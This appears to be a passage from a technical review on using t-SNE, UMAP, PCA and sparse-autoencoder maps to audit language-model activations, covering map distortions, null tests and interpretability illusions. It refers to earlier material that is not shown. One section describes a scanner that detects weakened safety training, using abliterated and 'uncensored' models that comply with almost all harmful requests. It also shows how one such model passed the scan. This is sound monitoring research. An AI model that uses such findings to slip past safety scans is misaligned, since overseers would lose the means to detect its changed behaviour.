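Single-cell genomics measures the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells, and researchers usually display the results with t-SNE or UMAP. Biologists have argued about these methods for years because they use the maps to look for unknown cell types. Chari and Pachter (2023) concluded in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* that such maps do more harm than good in exploratory work.

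Researchers compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the original data. The average Jaccard distance, which is one minus the fraction of neighbours in either set that appear in both, was above 0.7. That corresponds to fewer than 14 shared neighbours out of 30. Part of the loss came from PCA, which most pipelines apply before t-SNE or UMAP.

Chari and Pachter also merged two sets of pancreas cells with two different methods, which mixed the sets about equally well in the full space. On UMAP maps, one result looked well mixed and the other looked unmixed. An auditor who compares responses from two versions of a model by eye on such a map could be misled in the same way. In another test, they placed uniformly distributed random points on a UMAP map fitted to real cells, and the points took on a structure like that of the cells. Adding new responses to a finished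 map is therefore a poor way to find new groups, because an unfamiliar kind of response may scatter among the old ones.

Their best-known test used a neural network that arranged the cells in the shape of an elephant. They scored this map and maps made with t-SNE and UMAP on how well each kept the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. The elephant map scored about as well as the others, or better.

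Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but objected that both measure only how well a map preserves distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to do. They added measures of how well it preserves neighbourhoods and clusters.

| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of predicting a cell's type from its 10 nearest neighbours on the map | above 90% | below 62% |
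| Share of the 10 true nearest neighbours kept | 15% to 40% | below 5% |

The silhouette score of the cell types was also more than 0.3 higher on the t-SNE and UMAP maps. The type labels came from clustering, which might favour these methods, so Lause and colleagues repeated the comparison on simulated cells with known types. Again, only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types.

The two papers differ on one measurement. Chari and Pachter found that neighbours on the map predict a cell's type less accurately than neighbours in higher dimensions, whereas Lause and colleagues found them about as accurate or more so. Chari and Pachter used 50 neighbours, Lause and colleagues used 10, and the two teams did not use all the same datasets, which may explain the difference. Both teams agree that flat maps distort distances and that analysts should not run further calculations on map coordinates.

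On finding groups, the evidence favours the reply. The elephant test shows that t-SNE and UMAP distort distances, but it doesn't show that their clusters are arbitrary. De Bodt and colleagues mention a map of paper abstracts that exposed clusters of retracted papers, the kind of discovery an auditor hopes for. However, Lause and colleagues started from known cell types and tested whether they appear on the map, whereas an auditor sees an island and has to determine whether it is a real group. A method could show every real group and still add false ones. The rare groups in an audit may also be much smaller than a typical cell type. A group with far fewer members than the perplexity can merge into its surroundings, because t-SNE widens $\sigma_i$ until the effective number of neighbours roughly matches the perplexity.

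### A group that PCA hid

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) provides a clear example of an unexpected group. Wang, Baker and colleagues studied a small language model with three million parameters and 16 attention heads, the parallel units of its attention components. They mapped 260,000 tokens using susceptibilities instead of activations. A susceptibility measures how the error on one token varies with the model's overall error when the weights of one head change slightly. Each token had 16 susceptibilities, one per head.

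UMAP arranged the tokens in a long, thin body with a fin. The fin consisted of spaces and line breaks that followed other spaces and line breaks, and tokens nearer its edge followed more of them. On a plot of the first three principal components, which accounted for 98.4% of the variance, these tokens were in the middle of a larger cluster. Wang and colleagues infer that the fourth component or later ones separate them. A neighbour embedding can therefore reveal a group even if the components that separate it account for less than 2% of the variance.

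Wang and colleagues took several precautions against false clusters. They varied the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and kept only the patterns that appeared in every map. They also trained three more models from different random starts, and all of them had the fin, although it developed differently in some. The strongest evidence is that the average susceptibilities in the original 16 dimensions changed with the number of preceding spaces, which UMAP was not given.

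The data had only 16 dimensions, so an analyst could also have found the fin without UMAP by plotting all 120 pairs of components. Activations with 4,096 coordinates have more than eight million pairs, so a neighbour embedding saves far more work there. But the study doesn't show how well the method works at that scale. Wang and colleagues suspect that the fin is prominent because of how their tokenizer splits spaces.

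### Whether agreement between t-SNE and UMAP confirms a group

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used UMAP to map activations from Qwen3-4B. They gave the model 10,000 problems, each adding three long numbers, and recorded the final-layer activation when it produced the fifth digit of the answer. The map had ten regions, one for each possible digit. Each region contained three strands, corresponding to a carry of 0, 1 or 2 from the column to the right. Wrong answers mostly lay between regions.

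With 50 neighbours, UMAP scored 0.9953 for trustworthiness, t-SNE 0.9907 and PCA 0.8633. The similarity of the UMAP and t-SNE maps does not support the conclusion that the structure belongs to the activations as strongly as Wen and colleagues claim, because both methods start from the nearest neighbours in the full space and differ mainly in how strongly they pull neighbours together. De Bodt and colleagues report that the methods' different ways of weighting links matter little.

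If a few dominant coordinates, a difference in prompt format or a set of near-duplicates make the neighbours misleading, both maps will show the same false group. Agreement between the maps does make some other causes of a false group less likely, such as an unlucky starting layout or a quirk of one program.

The trustworthiness scores don't settle the matter either. If the map contained all 10,000 activations, a score of 0.9953 means that the 50 neighbours shown for each point exceed the allowed rank by an average of 47 places. All 50 could be false, with a typical true rank of about 97. That is still a small error among 10,000 points, and much smaller than the excess for PCA, which is about 1,357 places. But trustworthiness counts only false neighbours, and splitting a continuous cloud of points into two groups adds none. A map that does this can therefore score very well and still show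 a gap that doesn't exist.

Wen and colleagues have better evidence than the agreement of the two maps. They measured how far activations lay from the centre of a reference group in the original 2,560 dimensions, a calculation that doesn't depend on any map. For most of the ten groups of problems they compared, this distance varied in a regular way with the size of the sum carried over from the columns to the right. The digit and carry labels also come from the arithmetic, and UMAP did not use them. The strands are more informative than the regions for the ten digits, which are unsurprising in a final layer, where the model is about to write a digit.

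PCA showed the digit regions but not the strands. Wen and colleagues attribute the missing strands to the curved shape of the data, but the evidence shows only that the first two components, which capture 18% of the variance, don't separate them. Other components might, in which case curvature wouldn't be needed to explain the result.

### Maps of sparse-autoencoder features

Auditors can also map the features a model has learned instead of its responses. The sparse autoencoder, mentioned earlier, finds these features and rebuilds each activation $x$ from them:

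$$f_j(x) = \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x + b_j), \qquad x \approx c + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j$$

The number $f_j(x)$ is the strength of feature $j$, and the vector $d_j$ is its direction. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the total strength of the features, so most strengths are zero for any given token. On a map of features, each dot represents a direction $d_j$, and nearby dots represent features with similar directions.

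In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026) drew such maps for two versions of a classifier that detects suicide risk in online posts. One version was trained on real Reddit posts, and the other on a mixture of real posts and posts generated to cover neglected topics. For each version, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on its 768-dimensional activations. They coloured each feature by the topic whose posts activated it most strongly on average. The version trained on the mixture had more features for immigration, perfectionism and family issues, and these features often formed compact regions.

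Ghanadian and colleagues warn that the clusters depend on UMAP's settings, so they also measured separation without the map. They computed the cosine distance between the average feature strengths for posts on a topic and for unrelated Reddit posts. With the mixed training data, this distance rose from 0.015 to 0.199 for immigration and from 0.178 to 0.513 for relationship problems. It fell slightly for hopelessness and unemployment. But all the posts on the listed topics were generated and the unrelated ones were real, so some of the increase may have come from the classifier learning to tell generated text from human text.

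Features can be close together on a map without corresponding to a group of similar responses, because two features can point in similar directions and never be active in the same response. A larger autoencoder may also split one feature into several similar ones, creating a cluster that reflects the size of the autoencoder. Colouring features by dominant topic can also mislead, because even a feature that responds almost equally to all topics gets a colour. Feature maps are most useful for finding features similar to one that already looks dangerous. To judge what these features have in common, the auditor has to read the texts that activate each one most strongly.

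### Comparing with structureless data

Clustering programs find groups even in data that have none. Suppose the activations vary mostly in one direction and follow a bell curve along it. The k-means algorithm, which assigns every point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres, will cut the curve in half if the auditor asks for two clusters. The silhouette score along that direction is then about 0.55, which looks like good evidence of two groups.

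To find out what score a single cloud would produce, the auditor can generate artificial data with the same mean and covariance as the activations. With the principal components $v_j$, their variances $\lambda_j$ and random numbers $z_{ij}$ from a standard bell curve, each artificial point is

$$x_i^* = \bar{x} + \sum_j \sqrt{\lambda_j}\, z_{ij}\, v_j$$

The auditor generates, say, 200 such datasets with as many points as the real one and runs the same clustering on each. If the real silhouette score is higher than at least 95% of the artificial ones, a single bell-shaped cloud is an unlikely explanation. t-SNE or UMAP maps of a few artificial datasets, drawn with the settings used for the real data, also show how much clumping the method produces by itself.

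The comparison requires many more responses than dimensions. With too few responses, the artificial points vary in a smaller space than the one the real points came from, and their distances differ too much from one another. An auditor with 2,000 responses could first reduce the activations to a few dozen principal components, but might lose a group that depends on the discarded components.

A high score relative to the artificial data doesn't prove that there are separate groups, because a continuous curve or a cloud with a few extreme points can also differ from a bell-shaped cloud. The auditor should look for a gap between the clusters. One way is to find the clusters in half of the responses, draw a line through two cluster centres, and project the other half onto that line. Two peaks with few responses between them are good evidence of separate groups. Using the same responses for both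 steps would produce false gaps, as probes do on their training data.

### From a cluster to a finding

De Bodt and colleagues regard confirming patterns seen on a map as an open problem, so no standard test can replace the following steps.

1. Remove duplicates and tokens with very long vectors, and check for activations that are near neighbours of almost everything.
2. Cluster the activations in the full space or in many principal components, never on the two map coordinates. HDBSCAN, a method that looks for dense regions, can leave isolated responses unassigned, whereas k-means forces every response into a group.
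3. Repeat the clustering with other random seeds, other settings and random halves of the data. For each group, find the best match in every repetition and divide the number of shared members by the number in either group, counting only responses present in both runs. Discard groups for which this share is often low.
4. Compare the result with structureless data, and check for a gap in responses that did not help to find the clusters.
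5. Draw t-SNE and UMAP maps with several seeds and numbers of neighbours, and colour the points by the clusters from step 2. If an island has no matching cluster, treat it as a question to investigate. Don't read anything into its size, because t-SNE inflates dense clusters and compresses sparse ones, as Bioconductor's *Visualization* notes.
6. Check whether prompt format, topic, language or length explains each remaining group.
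7. Read a random sample from the group together with its nearest neighbours outside it, without knowing which is which. Write down what seems to distinguish the members.
8. Give that description to someone who hasn't seen the clusters and ask them to sort new responses with it. If their sorting matches the cluster whose centre is nearest to each new activation, the group has a meaning that people can recognise, and the auditor can use the sorted responses as labels for a probe.

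## Comparing distances between groups, layers and models

After finding or labelling several groups of responses, an auditor often wants to know how they relate, such as whether deceptive answers lie closer to roleplay than to honest mistakes, or whether fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) has moved harmful requests closer to harmless ones. Comparing groups requires reliable distances between points that are far apart. Comparing two versions of a model also requires a shared coordinate frame, so that the same position has the same meaning on both maps.

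### Why gaps on t-SNE and UMAP maps depend on the starting layout

*Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) analyses the forces that move points as t-SNE and UMAP build a map. In most current t-SNE programs, each point attracts only its nearest neighbours, and their number is about three times the perplexity, or 90 at a perplexity of 30. All points also repel one another, but this repulsion does not depend on distances in the full space and weakens quickly with distance on the map. Two large clusters that have moved apart on the map therefore exert almost no force on each other, whether the distance between them in the full space is 10 or 100.

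Kobak and Linderman measured how the starting layout affects the final map in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP* (2021). They mapped 7,000 points from a slightly noisy circle. From random starting positions, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP a tangled web with tears. Both recovered the circle when t-SNE started from a PCA map and UMAP from Laplacian eigenmaps, which computes a layout from the graph of neighbours.

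They then used three datasets of 320,000 to 820,000 cells. The table gives the correlation between distances in the full space and distances on the map. It also gives the reproducibility of the layout, which is the correlation between cells' positions on a map of all the cells and their positions on maps of random subsamples.

| Method and starting layout | Distance correlation | Reproducibility |
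|---|---|---|
| t-SNE, random | 0.32, 0.36, 0.18 | 0.29, 0.33, 0.06 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.59, 0.66, 0.28 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.92 |
| UMAP, random | 0.41, 0.38, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.21, 0.22 |
| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.70, 0.57, 0.30 | 0.94, 0.98, 0.49 |

UMAP preserved global structure better than t-SNE in an earlier comparison, but Kobak and Linderman showed that the whole advantage came from the methods' default starting layouts.

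A PCA start could in principle impose a false arrangement on the map, but *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* argues that a random start is worse, because the arrangement of the clusters then often depends on the random seed. That is a good reason to use PCA initialisation, but it doesn't make the gaps between clusters a reliable measure of distance. On the third dataset, t-SNE with a PCA start had a reproducibility of 0.92 and a distance correlation of only 0.28. An auditor who reruns the program and sees the same arrangement each time therefore learns little about whether it is correct.

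PCA initialisation also passes on the faults of the PCA map. If roleplay and honest mistakes differ only along the third component, they start on top of each other, and t-SNE may push them apart in an arbitrary direction. Even a correct starting layout can deteriorate. Wang and colleagues started the algorithms from the true positions of points on a two-dimensional curve, and the forces could still break up the curve's overall shape.

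### Methods that keep more of the overall layout

Metric MDS is designed to match every distance. In the comparison by de Bodt and colleagues, PCA and MDS maps had the highest correlations with the original distances. But MDS produced a fuzzy cloud without useful structure for the Wikipedia paragraphs, because their distances from one another were all similar. Activations are likely to cause the same problem.

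*SQuadMDS* (Lambert, de Bodt and colleagues, 2022) combines MDS with t-SNE. At each step, it divides the points into random groups of four, moves the points in each group to adjust the distances between them, and adds these movements to those of t-SNE. It uses groups of four because the distances to three other points fix a position in a plane. The resulting map is a compromise between the aims of the two methods, so the auditor still has to check how well it preserves distances.

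Wang and colleagues' PaCMAP adds weak attraction between moderately distant points. To choose each pair for a point, it draws six other points at random and links the point to the second nearest of them. Among 10,000 activations, that is typically about the 2,900th nearest neighbour. These links have a very high weight at first, which falls to zero after 200 of the 450 steps, so the program settles the overall arrangement before the details. Wang and colleagues describe the result as fairly but not completely robust to the starting layout. In the last 250 steps, the objective has no term that keeps distant groups at the right distance, so a gap twice as wide on the map need not be twice as wide in the full space.

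Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025), in *Cluster and then Embed*, cluster the data in the full space, map each cluster separately, and then shift, rotate or reflect these maps to match the distances between clusters as closely as possible. The last step can't distort distances within a cluster. However, clustering mistakes carry over to the final map, and the plane may still lack room for all the clusters. In one test with ten equally distant clusters, the mapped clusters formed a ring with room for only about four of them. Doubling the target distances between clusters removed almost all the overlap, but some clusters still ended up side by side and others on opposite sides of the map.

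An auditor who compares only three groups can show the distances between their centroids (mean activations) exactly, because three points always lie in a plane. Let $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ be the centroids of deceptive answers, roleplay and honest mistakes. The first axis points from $c_1$ to $c_2$. For the second, the auditor takes $c_3 - c_1$, subtracts its component along the first axis, and scales the remainder to length one. The auditor then projects the activations onto these two axes. The axes depend on the labels, so the auditor should plot only held-out responses. With four or more groups, some distortion of the distances is usually unavoidable.

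### Dividing by the spread within groups

Even an exact distance between centroids can be misleading. Suppose the centroids are at (0, 0) for deceptive answers, (6, 0) for roleplay and (0, 4) for honest mistakes. Within each group, the horizontal coordinate has a standard deviation of 3, perhaps because it reflects topic, and the vertical coordinate has a standard deviation of 1.

| Compared with deceptive answers | Roleplay | Honest mistakes |
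|---|---|---|
| Distance between centroids | 6 | 4 |
| Standard deviation along the line between them | 3 | 1 |
| Distance divided by standard deviation | 2 | 4 |
| Responses on the wrong side of a boundary halfway | 16% | 2.3% |

By raw distance, the deceptive answers are closer to honest mistakes. Relative to the spread, they are closer to roleplay, and the last row (which assumes bell curves) shows that they overlap with it far more. The second comparison is usually the one an auditor needs, because it indicates how easily the groups could be confused. For two groups whose projections onto the line between their centroids have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the separation is

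$$\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/2}}$$

Doubling the length of every activation does not change this number, so it is also suitable for comparing layers and models whose vectors differ in length.

Group size can distort centroid distances too. With $D$ coordinates that each have a standard deviation of $s$, sampling error adds about

$$D s^2 \left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)$$

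to the squared distance between the centroids of groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ responses. Suppose an auditor has 50 deceptive answers, 50 roleplay answers and only 10 honest mistakes, all drawn from the same cloud in 4,096 dimensions with $s = 1$. The deceptive centroid will be about 12.8 from the roleplay centroid and 22.2 from the centroid of the honest mistakes, although the groups don't differ at all.

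The auditor can remove this error by randomly splitting each group in half and computing the difference between the groups' centroids separately for each half. The dot product of the two difference vectors equals the true squared distance on average, because the sampling errors in the two halves are independent. The product can be negative when the true distance is small, and a negative value means that no distance was detected.

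### Why maps of different layers and checkpoints need a shared frame

Maps fitted separately to two layers, or to two checkpoints (saved versions of a model), can look different even if almost nothing has changed. Suppose topic has a variance of 10 and harmfulness a variance of 9 in the first checkpoint, and fine-tuning changes these to 9 and 10. PCA then puts harmfulness on the horizontal axis instead of topic, so the map seems to have turned by 90 degrees. The signs of the axes can also flip, and plotting programs usually choose new axis limits for each map. Maps from t-SNE and UMAP can change even between runs on the same data.

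There are three common remedies:

| Remedy | When it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fit one projection and apply it to all the data | Layers of one model, or a model and its fine-tuned versions | Changes along directions that the projection leaves out |
| Rotate one set of activations onto the other | Models that have processed the same prompts | Changes that the rotation cancels |
| Compare distance matrices in the full space | Any models that have processed the same prompts | The direction in which something moved |

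The simplest remedy is to fit one projection and use it for every map. Ning and colleagues reuse a fitted PCA on new activations and keep the axis limits fixed. This makes sense across layers because every layer reads from and writes to the same residual stream. A fine-tuned model also starts from its parent's weights, so its coordinates usually keep their meaning. The auditor should fit the projection to equal numbers of activations from each checkpoint, since axes fitted only to the old one could leave out a direction that fine-tuning created. The auditor should also subtract the same mean from all checkpoints, because subtracting each checkpoint's own mean would hide any shift shared by all its activations.

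Models trained separately don't share coordinates, even if their vectors have the same number of them. If both have processed the same prompts, the auditor can place the activations in two centred matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per prompt, and look for the rotation or reflection $R$ that brings $XR$ closest to $Y$. The solution comes from a singular value decomposition:

$$X^\top Y = U \Sigma V^\top, \qquad R = U V^\top$$

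If fine-tuning rotated the direction that represents harm, a rotation $R$ fitted to harmful prompts would undo the change the auditor is trying to measure. The auditor should therefore fit $R$ to neutral prompts and then apply it to the harmful ones. This requires more neutral prompts than dimensions, so the auditor usually has to reduce both sets of activations to a few dozen principal components first.

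An auditor can compare two models' distance matrices without aligning their activation spaces. The auditor computes the distance between every pair of prompts in each model, then the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. This works even if the models' vectors have different numbers of dimensions. To see how high a correlation could arise by chance, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle the order of the prompts in one model and recompute the correlation. The shuffling has to move whole prompts rather than individual distances, because distances that share a prompt are not independent.

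### Smooth curves from random paths

Auditors sometimes plot one response's activations layer by layer, or at each step of its reasoning, and join the points with a line. A smooth arc on such a map looks like an orderly process, but a random path can produce one too. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied paths in which every step is random and independent of the others. They proved that for a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, component $k$ has a share of the variance of

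$$\frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

The first principal component of a high-dimensional random walk accounts for 61% of the variance and the second for 15%, although the walk has no preferred direction. At step $t$ of $n$, the position on component $k$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi k t / n)$. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, the map of the first two components is a parabola. A simulation with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted curves.

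Random steps in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to one another, so the squared distance between two points on the path is proportional to the number of steps between them. PCA therefore shows the path as smooth waves. This holds for any distribution of steps with a mean of zero, provided the steps can vary in many more directions than there are steps. A path through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B could meet this condition, but a reasoning trace of several thousand tokens probably would not.

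If a random walk has a constant drift, its first principal component follows the drift and the others behave like those of a walk without drift. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the variance of an image classifier's weights during training was distributed similarly across components. A smooth curve through a series of training checkpoints is therefore weak evidence of distinct phases of learning.

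Data that vary only along a single ordering can also form an arc. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) examines votes in the US House of Representatives and shows that a hidden ordering produces a horseshoe when only short distances are informative. Suppose responses range from harmless to very harmful, but any two more than a few steps apart on that scale look equally different. A straight line would put the ends too far apart, so the points form a curve instead. The vertical axis then shows distance from the middle of the scale, not a second property, and harmless and very harmful responses can appear close together.

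Differences in timing can also create extra components. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* describes brain cells that all carry the same signal with slightly different delays. PCA returns the signal, followed by components that resemble its rates of change and look like additional signals. The same could happen in a language model if some coordinates respond to an event a few tokens later than others.

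Two checks help tell a real path from a random one. The auditor can compute the step from each layer to the next, multiply each step by +1 or −1 at random, add the steps up again, and repeat the PCA. If the randomized paths form arcs similar to the original, with similar shares of variance, the arc is not evidence about the model's reasoning. The auditor can also fit the axes to some responses and plot others. An independent random walk would hardly move along axes fitted to a different walk, whereas a sequence of changes common to many responses would still appear. To find where honest and deceptive responses diverge, the auditor would do better to compute their separation at each layer than to compare the shapes of two curves.

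### Google's activation-based model scanner

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) presents a scanner from Google Cloud that measures separation without drawing a map. Messenger built it to detect whether someone has weakened a model's safety training. The scanner uses 16 pairs of prompts for each of three concepts (harmful content, attempts to override the model's instructions, and requests it should refuse). One pair contains a question about how to build an explosive device and a question about how to build a birdhouse. The scanner records the activation at the last token, draws a line between the two centroids, and computes the separation defined above. It does this for layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth and keeps the highest value. A separation above 3.5 passes, and one below 2 counts as critical.

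Messenger tested 14 models and also gave each one 20 harmful requests to see how often it complied. The table shows eight of the models. In "abliterated" models, someone has tried to remove the direction associated with refusal.

| Model | Separation for harmful content | 95% interval | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 4.66 | 2.91–7.21 | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 5.67 | 4.03–10.30 | 57% |
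| Mistral 7B v0.3, instruction-tuned | 1.39 | 0.95–2.74 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no instruction tuning | 0.69 | 0.76–2.70 | 75% |
| Dolphin 2.9, trained without refusals | 1.32 | 1.22–4.08 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 3.33 | 1.82–5.27 | 93% |
| Gemma 2 9B, abliterated | 4.54 | 2.53–6.61 | 100% |
| DarkIdol, an "uncensored" Llama 3.1 8B | 5.45 | 2.36–6.08 | 97% |

To test the thresholds, Messenger left out one model at a time, reset the thresholds using the other 13, and classified the one left out. The result matched the expected category for 10 of the 14 models, or 71%. Always answering "pass" would have been right for seven. Two of the four errors arguably show a problem with the categories rather than the scanner, because the scanner rated the Mistral model and the abliterated Llama model critical, and both complied with nearly all the harmful requests. The other two, the abliterated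 Gemma model and DarkIdol, passed even though they also complied with almost all the requests. Across all 14 models, separation and compliance had a correlation of −0.55.

The individual scores are imprecise. Messenger estimated an interval for each score by resampling the 16 pairs, and 26 of the 42 intervals (three concepts for each model) included the pass threshold. The scores also tend to be too high, because the scanner chooses the layer and the line using the same prompts it then measures. Messenger recommends reporting the lower end of the interval, but two models score below their own intervals, so the resampling isn't fully reliable. It would address the bias directly to choose the layer and the line with half of the pairs and measure the separation with the other half.

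A second test compares the line between the centroids with that of a trusted version of the same model. The model fails if the cosine similarity is below 0.8 or the separation has changed by more than 20%. The test needs a shared frame, so it can't compare a Llama model with a Gemma model. The abliterated Llama model failed, with a similarity of 0.55. Messenger reports that the abliterated Gemma model failed too, but at the layer where the original Gemma's separation was greatest, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15%. Both values are within the limits, so this model fails only at layers where the similarity is lower, down to 0.70.

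Neither test caught DarkIdol. Its separation stayed above 4 at every layer between 20% and 90% of its depth, and its direction remained close to the original. Fine-tuning had hardly moved the representation of harm, yet the model complied with nearly every harmful request. Messenger suspects that the training changed how the last layers turn activations into text, but did not verify this. Messenger recommends testing the answers of any model that passes the scan.

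## Testing whether the model uses the structure a map shows

An accurate map of DarkIdol's activations could still have misled an auditor who took the separation between harmful and harmless requests as a sign that the model refuses the harmful ones. The properties discussed so far all concern how well a map matches the activations, not whether a difference between activations changes what the model does.

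### Features of the activations and features of the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, argues that this problem affects any method that examines one layer's activations in isolation, including PCA and sparse autoencoders. These methods find features of the activations, which are patterns in the numbers, but an auditor usually wants features of the model, which are the quantities its later layers compute with.

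1. Activations are transformed inputs, so they carry over patterns from the data that the model never uses. Suppose a model receives two numbers that always lie on a certain curve, but treats them as unrelated. The curve would appear on a map although it has no role in the computation.
2. A method may break up a pattern differently from the model. A sparse autoencoder might split a curve into 500 short segments where the model uses 100 directions.
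3. The most compact description of the activations may not be the model's own. If the inputs are red or blue squares and circles, an autoencoder tends to learn features such as "red square", while later layers may read colour and shape separately.
4. Computation leaves by-products. Suppose ten neurons together approximate $x^2$, and the next layer reads only one weighted sum of them. The activations also vary in other directions, and nothing in them marks the direction that matters.

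The post concludes that analysts need information from outside the layer, such as the model's weights or gradients. A gradient lists how fast an output changes as each coordinate of the activation changes.

One commenter replied that analysts can distinguish the two kinds of feature by altering a feature while the model runs and watching the output. Another argued that an imperfect breakdown is still useful, because knowing that a model represents "red" and "square" matters more than knowing whether it stores them together. Those defending the post answered that the same argument would apply to the raw coordinates, which also contain everything the model uses. A third commenter showed that PCA on the gradients recovers the right direction in the $x^2$ example. This supports the post's conclusion, since the gradients depend on the later layers.

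The authors agreed that their argument is not conclusive. Its first and last premises matter most for auditors because they explain how a map can show a clear group that has no effect on the model's behaviour. But the four examples are hypothetical, so they don't show how often this happens in language models.

### Three interpretability illusions

Analysts usually interpret an axis by reading the texts at its ends. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the interpretation can depend on the dataset. They ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through BERT, an early Google language model, and read the ten sentences that scored highest on individual coordinates of the final layer. On coordinate 221, the top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs, the top sentences from a Wikipedia dataset described dated events,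 and those from novels described characters taking objects out of pockets and bags.

Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for single coordinates and 82% of the sets for random directions. They both found one in only 14% of sets of random sentences. A random direction therefore looked as meaningful as a coordinate. Bolukbasi and colleagues say this is partly because each source occupies its own region of the space and neighbouring sentences resemble one another. The top ten sentences from one source often share a subject because they are neighbours, whatever the direction means elsewhere.

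Some directions did have a stable meaning across sources. Within a single source, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily along a coordinate for 23% to 30% of the word-coordinate pairs tested. Only 1.9% of the pairs showed this pattern in all four sources, which is still far more than chance would produce. An auditor who names an axis should therefore read the examples at both ends of it in several datasets and include some random directions as a control.

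Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether a model behaves the same way when it can use only the dimensions that a simplification keeps. They trained small models to match brackets nested up to ten deep, then ran them with the vectors that control attention projected onto their leading directions, much as PCA does. With only four dimensions, the simplified models made nearly the same predictions as the originals on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the originals remained almost perfect, but the simplified models often gave different answers.

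Models trained on Java code gave a similar result. Simplification changed more predictions on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. Simplifying an attention head that seems to copy earlier words had the largest effect. With that head reduced to 16 dimensions, the simplified model's predictions matched the original's on 75% of repeated words in Java and on as few as 61% in another language. A map used in an audit may also be less accurate in dangerous situations, because these may be rare in the data used to fit it.

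Low variance can explain such losses. Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report both an easy and a hard property of their inputs. When they kept only two principal components of the activations, one network still reported the easy property perfectly, but it needed at least four to report the hard one better than chance. Yet smaller changes to the activations flipped its answers about the hard property, so variance was a poor guide to how strongly a property's representation affected the network's answers. t-SNE did somewhat better than PCA when there was one easy property, but it also obscured the hard one when there were enough easy ones.

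Even changing the activations can mislead, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They studied subspace patching, in which an analyst runs a model on prompts A and B, then runs B again with its position along a direction $v$ (of length one) replaced by A's:

$$x_B' = x_B + (v \cdot x_A - v \cdot x_B)\, v$$

Even if the output now matches A's, the model may not store the relevant information along $v$. A tiny network shows why. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, so it returns $x$. The first number has no effect on the output. Changing the second would change the output, but the network sets it to zero for every input.

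Suppose the analyst patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the third number, even though $v$ doesn't include that number. This happens because patching along $v$ uses the difference between the inputs in the first number to change the second, which activates a normally dormant pathway.

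Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They used unfinished sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. They trained one direction in an MLP and another in the residual stream to make the model switch names. The table shows how much patching along each direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the other name on average.

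| What the patch replaced | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% |
| The trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part the next step ignores | 13.5% |
| The trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part the next step ignores | 127.5% |

The effect in the MLP came mostly from combining the direction with a part that normally can't affect the output. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, which is evidence that the model uses it.

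Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test can also reject a sound direction. In the tiny network, they took the direction of the third number, removed the part that the output ignores, and patched along the rest. The output rose from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. But this happened because the remaining vector was shorter than length one. Rescaling it to length one, as Makelov's code does, gives an output of 5. Rescaling also gives 5 for the misleading direction, because only one direction in the hidden layer affects the output. Neither version of the test can therefore distinguish the two directions in this network.

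Wu and colleagues also criticised the experiments. The MLP patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find any relevant structure. In a factual recall experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may not work on others. More fundamentally, Wu and colleagues regard the dormant pathway as a real fact about the network's geometry and reject the word "illusion".

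In *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), Christopher Potts, who co-wrote the reply, still considers the structure mathematically real but grants that it may not matter if no input could open the pathway. This concession is important for an audit because a pathway that no input opens can't explain what the model does in use, though an auditor can test only some of the possible inputs.

Newer work suggests that the problem extends beyond these older models. Potts describes a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that very powerful nonlinear methods can find arbitrary structure in a network. Potts also cites a 2026 paper by Grant and colleagues, which found that altered activations always differ non-trivially from natural ones. An analyst who alters activations may therefore be testing the model in a state it never normally enters.

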